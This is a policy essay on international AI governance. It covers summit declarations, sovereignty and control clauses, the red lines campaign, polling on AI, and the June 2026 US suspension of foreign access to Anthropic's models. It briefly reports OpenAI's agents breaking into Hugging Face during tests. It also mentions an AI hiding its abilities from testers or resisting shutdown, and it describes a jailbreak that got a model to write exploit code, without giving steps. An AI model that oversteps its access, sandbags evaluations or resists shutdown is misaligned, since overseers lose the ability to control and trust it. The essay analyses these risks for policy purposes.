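Britain's decisions on signing are harder to explain from the texts. In *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, the BBC reported the government's view that the Paris statement lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and didn't address the harder questions about national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it hard to tell what the government disagreed with. Britain endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which contains even less on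 both subjects, and both times it made the same choice as the United States.

The summit declarations gained signatures as their commitments weakened. Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 signatory countries and organisations in the first days and called the week "thinner on binding commitments". But the hosts also invited more countries each time, so the number of signatures would have grown even if the text had stayed the same.

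### Texts with both clauses

China wrote two of the three texts that contain both a sovereignty clause and a control clause, and it signed the third. Its 2023 Initiative makes "R&D entities", meaning companies and laboratories, responsible for keeping AI under human control. It calls for their systems to be open to review, monitoring and tracing but doesn't specify by whom, so a national regulator could do all of this without sharing the results abroad.

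The Initiative's sovereignty clause applies to anyone who supplies AI to other countries. It could support some kinds of inspection, because a government entitled to have foreign suppliers obey its laws can pass a law that requires testing. An African testing condition would be roughly this kind of law. It would cover only AI that a company wanted to sell there, not what the company did in its own laboratory.

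The Initiative also gives all countries "equal rights to develop and use AI" and opposes "exclusive groups" that obstruct others, as well as "unilateral coercive measures". Washington had tightened its controls on chip exports to China the day before Xi's announcement, so these passages were probably aimed at those controls. The passages conflict with enforcement more directly than the sovereignty clause does. A government that took them literally would have to oppose an alliance that withheld chips from a country building superintelligence, even if the alliance was right about the danger.

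The Action Plan of 2025 goes into more detail about safety, proposing that countries share information about risks, prepare emergency responses and work on "building mutual recognition platforms for safety assessment". Under mutual recognition, each country tests its own systems and the others accept the results, as many countries do with approvals for cars and medicines. This is probably as much scrutiny as a strict view of non-interference allows. Mutual recognition works for cars because a bad approval shows up in accidents, which foreign regulators can see. If an AI system hid its abilities from testers at home, other countries might see no sign of this until the system had done serious damage.

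The BRICS leaders promised human oversight, but in a text that deals "strictly" with non-military AI. They also agreed to address risks "in accordance with national policies and security considerations", which leaves each government to decide for itself how to do so. In their paragraph on artificial general intelligence (AGI), the leaders warned that AGI in the hands of a few could create "new forms of technological dependence", but they did not give the warning about loss of control that one would expect there.

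A sovereignty clause may still have made it easier for some countries to promise oversight. Russia and Iran, which were not at Bletchley, both accepted as BRICS members the principle that humans should have ultimate authority over AI. But China, which insists on sovereignty more than most countries, signed at Bletchley without such a clause two weeks after announcing a proposal that had one. China evidently did not require the clause, perhaps because the Bletchley commitments did not threaten any country's independence.

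Sovereignty texts have also led to a treaty. On 16 July 2026, 29 countries, including Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai (The Next Web, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*). China's foreign ministry describes the organization as independent and following the purposes of the UN Charter (*Signing Ceremony of the Agreement*, 2026). At least seven more countries, including Vietnam, Iran and Tanzania, signed two weeks later, according to Fudan University (2026).

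Joining an organisation is a bigger step than endorsing a declaration, so this is evidence that governments concerned about sovereignty will form a coalition. China says the organisation's aim is cooperation and global governance. Whether the organisation becomes a safety coalition depends on whether members accept limits on what they build or let one another inspect it.

### Non-interference and inspection

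A state can accept inspections without giving up its sovereignty. In 1923 the Permanent Court of International Justice held that entering into a treaty is itself an exercise of sovereignty, even when the treaty restricts what the state may do afterwards. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires most of its members to admit inspectors, but it also gives them the right to withdraw as an exercise of their sovereignty. A government that has admitted inspectors can also expel them, as North Korea did before it built a bomb.

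In one respect, the chemical weapons treaty is a better model for AI than the nuclear inspection system. An inspectorate for frontier AI would have to start with the countries that already have the technology, the United States and China. Under the chemical treaty, inspectors went to the countries that had the weapons and watched the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes. By law, only countries without nuclear weapons must admit inspectors from the nuclear agency, the IAEA, while the recognised nuclear powers choose which checks to accept.

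That total covers only the stockpiles that governments declared. Syria joined the treaty in 2013, and investigators later blamed its air force for chemical attacks in 2017 and 2018. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none did in the first 25 years. Governments seem reluctant to use even the intrusive powers they have agreed to, possibly because they expect the same treatment.

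Non-interference rules out coercing a state that never agreed to the rules. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) defends such coercion. It compares MIRI's proposed halt to AI development with wartime alliances between enemies, such as the one between Churchill and Stalin. It distinguishes the halt from nuclear non-proliferation, which keeps a technology out of the wrong hands, because MIRI's agreement would stop everyone, including the superpowers, from building superintelligence. MIRI also rejects deterrence, arguing that some governments and companies would want superintelligence too much to be frightened off, and concludes that the others must make building it impossible.

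MIRI concedes that superintelligence is not a clear, external enemy like Nazi Germany. Another weakness of the analogy to wartime alliances is that allies rarely inspect each other. The United States hid its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union while the two were allies, and Stalin learned about it from spies. A halt to AI development would require rivals to open their most secret laboratories to one another, so the history of alliances is better evidence that enemies can cooperate against an outsider than that they can verify each other's promises.

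Open models allow some scrutiny without inspectors. The BRICS leaders and the Chinese government both encourage open-source AI, and the BRICS statement says one reason is that outsiders can "scrutinize, audit, and contribute to" the systems. A Kenyan university could test a downloadable Chinese model without asking Beijing. But outsiders can do this only after release, when nobody can recall the model, and a model can cause harm before then, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during the company's own tests.

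Under the UN Charter, the UN may not intervene in matters that fall essentially within a state's domestic jurisdiction, but the Security Council may still take enforcement measures when it finds a threat to peace. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes how AI came before the Council in September 2026, during the week when national leaders gather for the General Assembly. A Council briefing creates no commitments. The Council could in principle order inspections of a laboratory, but the United States and China can each veto such an order, so this power is most useful against countries with no frontier developers.

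### Calls from campaigners and scientists

Campaigners have asked for much more than governments have agreed to. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), organised by the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, asked governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that no AI system or user may cross. The organisers give examples without endorsing particular limits. One example is a ban on systems that can copy or significantly improve themselves without explicit human permission. Another, the "termination principle", would prohibit developing any system that people can't shut down immediately if they lose control of it.

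More than 300 prominent people and 90 organisations have signed. Several are Chinese, including the computer scientist Andrew Yao, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and the model developer Z.ai. Other signatories include OpenAI's chief scientist, Anthropic's head of information security and Rachel Adams, who co-wrote the African safety agenda that treats dependence on foreign AI as digital colonialism. None of these people can commit a government, but the list shows that concern about loss of control isn't confined to Western safety researchers.

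The organisers propose a treaty, national regulators to enforce it, and an international body modelled on the IAEA to check compliance independently. They appeal to self-interest without mentioning sovereignty, calling international cooperation "the most rational form of national self-interest" in the face of threats that cross borders. They also describe red lines as the lowest common denominator on which states can agree. That makes the proposal easier for states to accept, but judging by New Delhi, they may not agree on any limits.

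Their account of progress is generous. They report that the same six risks, including loss of control, emerged "independently" at every workshop they held in the first six months, but they chose the participants. They also list Vance among the leaders who support binding international guardrails, which is hard to reconcile with his speech in Paris.

ControlAI, which Andrea Miotti founded, campaigns among legislators. In *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, Miotti (2026) writes that more than 150 lawmakers in Britain and Canada have warned of the threat of extinction and called for binding limits, up to a ban. The figure is the campaign's own, and it combines support for a ban with support for milder limits. A British or Canadian law wouldn't stop a laboratory in California, so the lawmakers matter mainly because they can press their governments to seek a treaty.

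Miotti has elsewhere called superintelligence a threat to national sovereignty, and here he makes nearly the same argument without using the word "sovereignty". He observes that international security assumes humans control the most dangerous weapons, and that a system able to overpower any country's armed forces would end that assumption. He argues that no country has an interest in anyone, "including itself", building such a system. This is close to Hobbes's idea of sovereignty as undivided power, with a machine as the rival. The argument gives a nationalist government a reason to accept foreign inspectors if it believes the machine could escape its control.

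In the essay, Miotti proposes that the United States ban superintelligence at home and then organise an agreement based on "trust but verify". He thinks other countries could check compliance because the industry is so concentrated. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced chips, using ASML's machines, and large data centres are visible from satellites. The Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of one in the United Arab Emirates. Miotti warns that better algorithms and smaller hardware could make such monitoring impossible within a few years.

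Satellites can find a building and estimate its power supply, but learning what the computers inside are training would require entering the building or monitoring the chips directly. The supply chain Miotti describes also belongs to "Western countries and like-minded democracies", and members could use export controls and sanctions against outsiders. This helps enforcement but makes diplomacy harder, because it resembles the exclusive group that China's Initiative opposes. A treaty with China as a founding member would avoid this problem.

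Miotti cites the fact that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945 to show that rivals can reach agreement. But India, Pakistan and North Korea all tested nuclear weapons after the Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970. The world has survived nine nuclear powers, but if Miotti is right, it might not survive one country building superintelligence.

### Results by November 2026

In September 2026 Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, joined the campaign for red lines on AI. *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told the Human Rights Council a handful of men had almost unlimited power over the technology. He also asked for independent verification and common safety limits, according to Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026). His speech addressed both the concentration of power and existential risk,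 and the outside checks he proposed would apply to a national champion as much as to an American company.

The organisers of the Red Lines call had hoped that governments would endorse the first limits in New Delhi, and that by the end of 2026 either the General Assembly or a group of willing ministers would invite or launch negotiations. New Delhi produced no limits. In September, 22 countries issued a declaration that promised human control and asked for a new institution to be explored, which is the nearest equivalent to the ministers' statement the organisers had hoped for. The US–China dialogue of the same month does not require either country to admit inspectors. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported that on 24 November the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, was still urging countries to establish safeguards within a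 year, which would mean by late 2027.

Governments have negotiated longest about human control over weapons, and in November 2026 those talks again failed to produce binding rules. Brazil, Austria, Mexico and four other countries had proposed negotiations on rules to stop machines from killing without human control or accountability. After a week in Geneva, the participants agreed only to "elaborate" on a possible accord by 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that nearly 100 of the 128 member states wanted a binding treaty, which the United States, Russia and Israel opposed.

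The talks operate by consensus, so a single government can block a proposal. This protects sovereignty more effectively than any clause in a declaration. The year before, Russia had accepted "ultimate authority and oversight from humans" as a BRICS member, in a text that left out military uses. In these talks, it opposed binding rules on those uses. Brazil hosted that BRICS summit and was one of the seven countries that wanted the negotiations, so a government can use sovereignty language and still support limits.

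A majority blocked by vetoes can leave the forum and write its own treaty, as the countries that banned landmines did in 1997. The Red Lines organisers cite that treaty as proof that middle powers can act without the largest military powers. A country that gives up landmines has fewer mines in its soil whatever its neighbours do, but a ban on uncontrollable AI without the United States and China would leave its members exposed to a system that escaped from either country.

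## Opinion surveys and framing experiments

A country that joins a treaty without the United States and China needs voters who will accept displeasing both. Polls suggest that many people sympathise with the aims of such a treaty. Most Europeans like the idea of depending less on American technology, and most Americans want AI companies to slow down or prove that their systems are safe. But pollsters usually ask about dependence and dangerous AI in separate surveys, so it is hard to tell whether people who want independence would also accept limits on AI or would rather pay for a national model.

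### Europeans on American technology

Many Europeans feared losing access to American digital services months before Washington cut off foreign users of Anthropic's models in June 2026. In January, SWG and Polling Europe surveyed 5,079 people in all 27 EU countries. According to Digi24's *Cât de dependentă este Europa de tehnologia SUA*, 86 per cent thought it "plausible" that the United States would suddenly restrict Europe's access to digital services, and 59 per cent said this was already a real and concrete risk. A recent example was the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, who lost his Microsoft email account in 2025 after American sanctions.

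Between 6 and 16 March, YouGov asked more than 1,000 people in each of France, Germany, Spain, Italy and Poland about replacing American services such as data storage, email and payments with European ones. Scott (2026) reported in *Almost Two-Thirds of Europeans Back Replacing US Tech, Poll Finds* that just over 60 per cent thought it a good idea and 13 per cent a bad one, but 41 per cent thought it unrealistic. In Poland, about 50 per cent supported it and 38 per cent had no opinion.

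Europeans' distrust of foreign companies doesn't mean they have much trust in European companies or their own governments. The same month, the pollster Cluster17 asked 6,698 people in Spain, Germany, France, Italy, Poland and Belgium who handles personal data responsibly. InfoCom's *Έλλειμμα εμπιστοσύνης των Ευρωπαίων στις αμερικανικές τεχνολογικές εταιρείες* (2026) reports that 84 per cent distrusted American companies and 93 per cent Chinese ones. Only 51 per cent trusted European companies, and 45 per cent trusted their own government. Some people may therefore support European technology only as the least bad option, and a state-run national model might not satisfy them.

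Evidence from after the cut-off is thinner. On 24 June, Euronews' *Do EU citizens want the bloc to limit its reliance* (2026) reported a study showing that Europeans wanted less dependence on foreign technology, but the researchers had probably finished their interviews before the cut-off twelve days earlier. Bertelsmann Stiftung's *Mehrheit der Europäer:innen befürwortet digitale Alternativen aus Europa* (2026), published on 30 October, reports that 67 per cent of people across the EU are open to European AI applications, social media and other services. That is higher than YouGov's figure in March, but the foundation asked a different question in more countries, so the difference does not measure the effect of the cut-off. A pollster would have to repeat a question from before June to measure that effect.

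### Americans on slowing or banning AI

The Future of Life Institute supports its call for a prohibition on superintelligence with a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans opposed building it under current conditions. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports the results of the poll, which surveyed 2,000 US adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025. The 64 per cent combines the 30 per cent who said that nobody should ever develop "superhuman AI" with the 34 per cent who would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Another 16 per cent would let companies develop it in the normal way or as fast as possible. The poll is good evidence of public support for the conditional ban that the institute's statement demands, but fewer than one in three respondents supported a permanent ban.

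The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 17 per cent of respondents chose "never" for AI that only matches human experts. Respondents first read that superhuman systems could "anticipate and outmaneuver human organizations" and might arrive within weeks of expert-level AI. They also read that proponents expected enormous benefits and critics extreme risks, which is reasonably balanced. Few people have a settled opinion on superhuman AI, so this description probably affected their answers.

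Three more polls followed in the autumn of 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* covers one by Reuters and Ipsos, CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* covers one by YouGov, and the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) covers one by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC.

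| Source | Respondents (US adults) | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryson Gillette | 2,000, 29 September–5 October 2025 | How should superhuman AI be developed? | 64% never, or only once controllable and safe |
| Future of Life Institute | The same 2,000 | Support for an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% in favour |
| CBS News | 2,051, 16–18 September 2026 | Slow AI development, stop it or continue? | Slow it, but don't stop it |
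| The Straits Times | 1,277, four days to 20 September 2026 | Would slowing AI development be good or bad? | 55% good, 13% bad |
| The Straits Times | The same 1,277 | Which matters more, safe development or staying ahead of other countries? | 73% safety, 23% staying ahead |
| Los Angeles Times | National sample, published 8 October 2026 | Is AI developing too fast, too slowly or about right? | 64% too fast, 8% too slowly, 27% about right |

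The number 64 appears in the table for three different questions, and only the first is specifically about superhuman AI. Roussel and colleagues write that a Reuters/Ipsos poll corroborates the institute's 64 per cent, but in the May 2023 poll they cite, 61 per cent said that AI threatened humanity's future, which people can believe while still opposing a ban.

Reuters/Ipsos made people choose between safety and staying ahead, and far more chose safety. When pollsters ask about each aim separately, many people want both. In the AP–NORC poll, about eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly under half said the same about competing with China. YouGov's respondents wanted to slow AI down and also to develop it faster than China. In the Future of Life Institute's poll, 59 per cent thought that competing with other countries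 was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66 per cent thought that the risk of it becoming impossible to control was a good reason not to. These shares total 125 per cent, so at least a quarter of respondents must have accepted both reasons. A politician could win over these voters by talking only about rivalry or only about control.

Small changes in wording seem to matter less. In April 2023 Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked 2,444 US adults about a pause on some AI research, in more neutral terms than YouGov had used shortly before. Support was slightly lower, and Rethink Priorities thought its wording might explain the difference.

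### Preferences in seven countries

These polls leave out the Global South. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in December 2025, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. They used a conjoint experiment, in which people repeatedly choose between two invented proposals whose features vary at random, so that researchers can estimate how much each feature changes people's choices. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and applied nationally or internationally.

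Safety had by far the largest effect. The gap between safety and innovation was 12 percentage points, so people chose a proposal that put safety first about 56 per cent of the time. International rules had an advantage of only about three points over national ones. Respondents in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, while Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Support for international rules was therefore weakest in China and the United States, the two countries that dominate frontier AI. The results from India and Brazil are encouraging for the middle powers' proposed agreement, which needs populous members.

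These proposals concerned AI in workplaces, policing and warfare, so a preference for safety did not necessarily reflect concern about loss of control. An Indian respondent, for example, could have preferred safety because they feared biased police software. India also had one of the weakest preferences for safety, and China's was too small to be statistically significant.

Lundgren and Tallberg also asked people whether countries should cooperate on global problems even when this reduces national sovereignty. Those who agreed had a stronger preference for international AI rules. The two views are nearly the same, and because the study didn't assign these attitudes at random, the result can't show how people react when a politician appeals to sovereignty.

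### What warnings do

In the digital colonialism debate, critics of the 2023 pause letter feared that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this in three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, of whom 1,500 were British and the rest American. People read five news headlines with short introductions, either about AI as a catastrophic threat, about harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits. A control group read none. All participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how serious they would be.

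The catastrophic headlines raised people's rating of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which participants considered more likely than catastrophe whatever they had read. In the second experiment, people who had read the catastrophic headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but this difference just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests and did not recur in the larger third experiment.

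The finding weakens the claim that individuals have a limited capacity for worry. It provides little evidence about ministries and foundations, whose budgets and staff are limited. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, therefore leaves open whether extinction stories affect funding and regulatory attention. The results Hoes and Gilardi report are also about perceived risk, not support for a law.

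Campaigners care more about what makes people act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that those about AI's threats to jobs and children had the most potential to mobilise them. Messages about existential risk did worst in every demographic group. The paper suggests this is because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and engage less with dangers unlike anything in their own lives. The test came before the Hugging Face breach, which made the danger less abstract. The paper is also a campaign group's preprint, though the result must have been unwelcome to people who worry about extinction themselves.

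A 2018 American experiment (Zhang, 2019) comes closest to comparing a national message with a warning about control. One group read an argument for staying ahead of China in AI. Another read that the two countries might race to deploy military systems they did not fully understand or could not control. A third read an appeal to common humanity, and a control group read none of these. Respondents then rated their support for investing more in military AI and for cooperating more with China. On average, they weakly supported both. Only the warning made much difference, by reducing support for military investment.

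### An experiment on sovereignty and control

None of these experiments compares a sovereignty message with a loss-of-control message, although there may be others that do. The 2018 study can't fill this gap, because an American reading about staying ahead is in a different position from a Belgian reading about depending on American suppliers. It also had no group that read both arguments, which politicians often use together.

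A suitable experiment would assign people at random to four groups:

1. The first group reads neither message.
2. The second reads that the country depends on foreign companies for AI.
3. The third reads that people may lose control of AI systems, whoever owns them.
4. The fourth reads both.

Everyone would then say whether they supported a publicly funded national model and, separately, an international limit on the most capable AI, since many people would want both. Each proposal should also state what people would have to accept, such as a tax increase for the model and foreign inspectors in domestic data centres for the limit.

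The messages need to be equally long and must not overlap. Avoiding overlap is difficult because real texts mix the arguments. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) describes an experiment that gave some AI experts an extract from Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness*, which urges the United States to beat China to superintelligence and also warns that controlling it will be difficult. If a reader's views change after an essay like that, researchers can't tell which argument changed them.

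Let L be the percentage in each group who support the international limit, with the subscripts 0 for neither message, S for sovereignty, C for loss of control and SC for both. The effect of sovereignty language alone is L<sub>S</sub> − L<sub>0</sub>. The warning about control changes that effect by

$$D = (L_{SC} - L_{C}) - (L_{S} - L_{0}).$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that support for the limit is 50 per cent with neither message, 45 with sovereignty alone, 62 with the warning alone and 64 with both. Sovereignty language then lowers support by five points on its own but raises it by two among people who have also read the warning, so D is 7. A government that wanted a safety coalition could safely talk about sovereignty as long as it also talked about control. If support with both messages were 52, sovereignty language would cancel most of the warning's effect. The same calculation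 for the national model would show whether alarm about AI leads to demand for a domestic version.

Researchers need about 1,600 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a five-point difference between two groups when support is near half. Detecting a D of five points takes about 3,100 per group, or roughly 12,500 in each country. Hoes and Gilardi recruited nearly as many across their three studies, so the cost is manageable for one country but high for seven. Results might differ widely between France, India and the United States. Researchers would also need to survey people again some weeks later to see whether any effect lasted.

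### From opinion to policy

Even a perfect experiment would measure only what citizens say they want, and policy can differ from that. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which favours innovation and leaves much to the market, is the least consistent with public preferences, including those of Americans. In the AP–NORC poll, 67 per cent of Americans disapproved of Donald Trump's handling of AI, but he has continued to oppose a slowdown.

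Governments can ignore such majorities partly because few people base their vote on AI. In June 2025 the Seismic Foundation, where Trippenbach works, surveyed about 2,000 people in each of the United States, Britain, France, Germany and Poland. Respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. Trippenbach and colleagues cite research showing that when the public cares little about an issue, elites and institutions mostly determine policy. AI has been in the news far more since then, and 69 per cent of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents said they had followed the companies' calls for a slowdown, but this does not show whether they would change their vote over it.

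Policymakers may also want something different from poll respondents. In the seven-country experiment, people with high education, high incomes and managerial or professional jobs favoured safety less strongly than others did, and most officials and ministers belong to that group.

Politicians also influence public opinion. About three-quarters of Democrats but only half of Republicans told AP–NORC that AI was developing too fast, and the gap may partly reflect a Republican president's enthusiasm for AI. European leaders had been promoting digital sovereignty for years before pollsters asked about replacing American services, so agreement between a government and its voters doesn't show which persuaded the other.

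## The June 2026 cut-off of foreign access to Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreigners from using Anthropic's two newest models, and the company switched them off for everyone. The US government lifted the order 18 days later. American officials described the order as a security measure, but it strengthened the case for digital sovereignty in Europe, where many people took it as proof that a foreign government could switch off technology their countries relied on.

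### From launch to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on Tuesday 9 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards, mainly against its use for hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that look for and repair weaknesses in important software. Testers from the American government and Britain's AI Security Institute tried to break Fable's safeguards before the launch.

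The reported trigger for the order was a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model past its safeguards. Researchers at Amazon found one that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Amazon has invested in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so reporting the problem could hurt its own interests. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House on 11 June. He also told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of every company's frontier models, Fortune (2026) reported.

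Politico's *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026) reconstructs the next day's events from anonymous sources. Bessent and other officials held three calls with Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and urged him to withdraw the model voluntarily. Amodei replied that the bypass was narrow and asked for more time and information. A senior White House official said the government had spent hours begging the company to cooperate. A person close to Anthropic denied that there had been any begging and said the company was given only a 90-minute deadline and no details of the threat.

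The US government's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order covered every foreign national inside or outside the United States, including the company's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

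| From | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The general public | Vetted organisations |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | About 100 US organisations |
| 1 July | The general public | The same US organisations; on 30 June Anthropic was still discussing wider access with the government |

On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick eased the restrictions in a second letter. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter exempted "certain trusted partners", their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) puts the number of partner organisations at around 100.

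On 30 June Lutnick lifted the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had promised to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on standards for present and future releases, and to report malicious activity. It had also trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests, which blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. The classifier also blocked more harmless requests than before, especially in ordinary programming work.

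*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by two lawyers at the American firm Spencer Fane, points out that under the letter Commerce kept the right to reimpose the controls "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Commerce set no criteria for doing so and gave Anthropic no right to notice, a hearing or an appeal. Anthropic's customers, including foreign ones, had no part in the arrangement.

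### What the US government left unexplained

The first letter did not describe the danger. On 18 June four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions, published in the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked which tests lay behind the order, whether other models had the same abilities, whether Anthropic had had a chance to fix the problem, and who would decide when access could return. They wanted answers by 26 June.

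Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce office in charge of export controls, gave the closest thing to an official explanation in July. S&P Global (2026) reports that he told a House committee the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would not confirm or deny that Jassy had raised concerns. When members asked who had done the evaluation, he pointed to another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models.

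This is hard to fit with Anthropic's account. Anthropic says CAISI later tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, CAISI thought well of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly justified the order. Only CAISI could confirm what it found and when, and Anthropic has an interest in quoting it favourably. According to Politico, officials also had the National Security Agency look at Amazon's findings, so they may have had evidence Anthropic never saw.

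Anthropic's main defence was that the bypass gave nobody a new ability. It said that much weaker models found the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tried could produce the same demonstration. One of these was Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI that the US government had no power to switch off. About 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting Anthropic. The signatories use such models in their work, but they are also well placed to judge whether the technique was dangerous.

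The order's inclusion of Mythos 5 is also odd. A way round Fable's safeguards reveals little about a model that only vetted organisations could use and that had fewer safeguards to get round. *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) offers an explanation that would fit better. It cites one anonymous source, who said the White House suspected that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had never raised this in their conversations about the jailbreak and the controls. The government has not confirmed the claim.

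Others suspected that the cut-off was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. In March the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk after it refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, denied that the two disputes were connected. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, argued that using export controls against an out-of-favour company without published criteria discredits the controls as a legitimate tool.

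### Was the nationality rule a legal shortcut?

Ballesteros, in *When access to frontier AI becomes a geopolitical switch*, draws on press reports to suggest that the nationality rule was a fast and legally available way to force a wider pause, and not simply a move against Europe.

The events of 12 June support this. Officials had first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model altogether, which would have stopped Americans from using it too, but they had no obvious power to order that. Ten days earlier President Trump had signed an executive order that set up voluntary reviews of new models and expressly ruled out mandatory licensing. That left export law, under which Commerce can send a company an "is informed" letter. The letter imposes a licence requirement at once, without public consultation and, Kessler said, without necessarily having the usual review by other departments. Such a letter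 can restrict only foreigners' access, but in practice this one stopped everyone from using the model.

The legal argument was strained in several places. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that Commerce cited a rule about military intelligence in a short list of countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. But the order applied to everyone who was neither an American citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, including civilians using Fable for routine work in countries such as the Netherlands.

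It was also uncertain whether using a model over the internet counts as an export, since the user receives only answers and the model never leaves the company's servers. Commerce had issued opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it, although a bill that hasn't been enacted is weak evidence of what existing law means. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, still found the legal framework plausible, because the rules cover information needed to use controlled items, and some of the model's answers might help with cyberattacks. However, the letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers.

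A customer with employees in Canada, Legion LegalTech, sued on 23 June to overturn the order. Commerce withdrew the controls a week later.

The partial restoration of access on 26 June counts against the idea that nationality was only a device. Until then Americans and foreigners had lost the same access, but that day about 100 American organisations got Mythos 5 back. Anthropic had extended the Mythos programme on 2 June to about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, but its international partners had to wait for further talks with the government. Officials probably chose the nationality rule because it was quick, and the rule then seems to have determined who waited longest.

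### A security brake

Washington saw the order as a restriction on a risky product. Sacks called the jailbreak serious and said he hoped Anthropic would fix it and return Fable to general release. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reported the same view. Anthropic accepted such restrictions in principle. Days before the letter, Amodei had written that governments should be able to block models that independent assessment showed to be unacceptably risky. After the letter, the company said governments should have that power under a law with clear standards.

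The cut-off worked within hours, but the danger was that people would misuse Fable, and nobody suggested that it was acting on its own. A loss of control would be a much harder test, because an AI system resisting shutdown would act before its developer received a letter ordering a cut-off.

Restricting access by nationality is also poorly suited to such an emergency. Rozenshtein warns that barring foreigners could exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem, because frontier labs employ many foreigners. Read literally, the order also excluded foreign testers in Britain's AI Security Institute, who had examined Fable's safeguards before its release. It did not restrict what a lab's American staff could do with models on its own premises. A ban on foreign customers would not have stopped OpenAI's agents from breaking into Hugging Face a month later.

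The government could still restrict access after lifting the order. Kessler told Congress that companies now know his office has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary procedure. CEPA, a Washington think tank, concluded that the controls had turned voluntary review into required oversight. On 26 June, OpenAI released its GPT-5.6 models first to a small group of partners at the government's request (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). That restriction was based on invitation rather than nationality and caused far less outcry abroad, although people outside the chosen group had to wait in both cases.

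### A foreign switch

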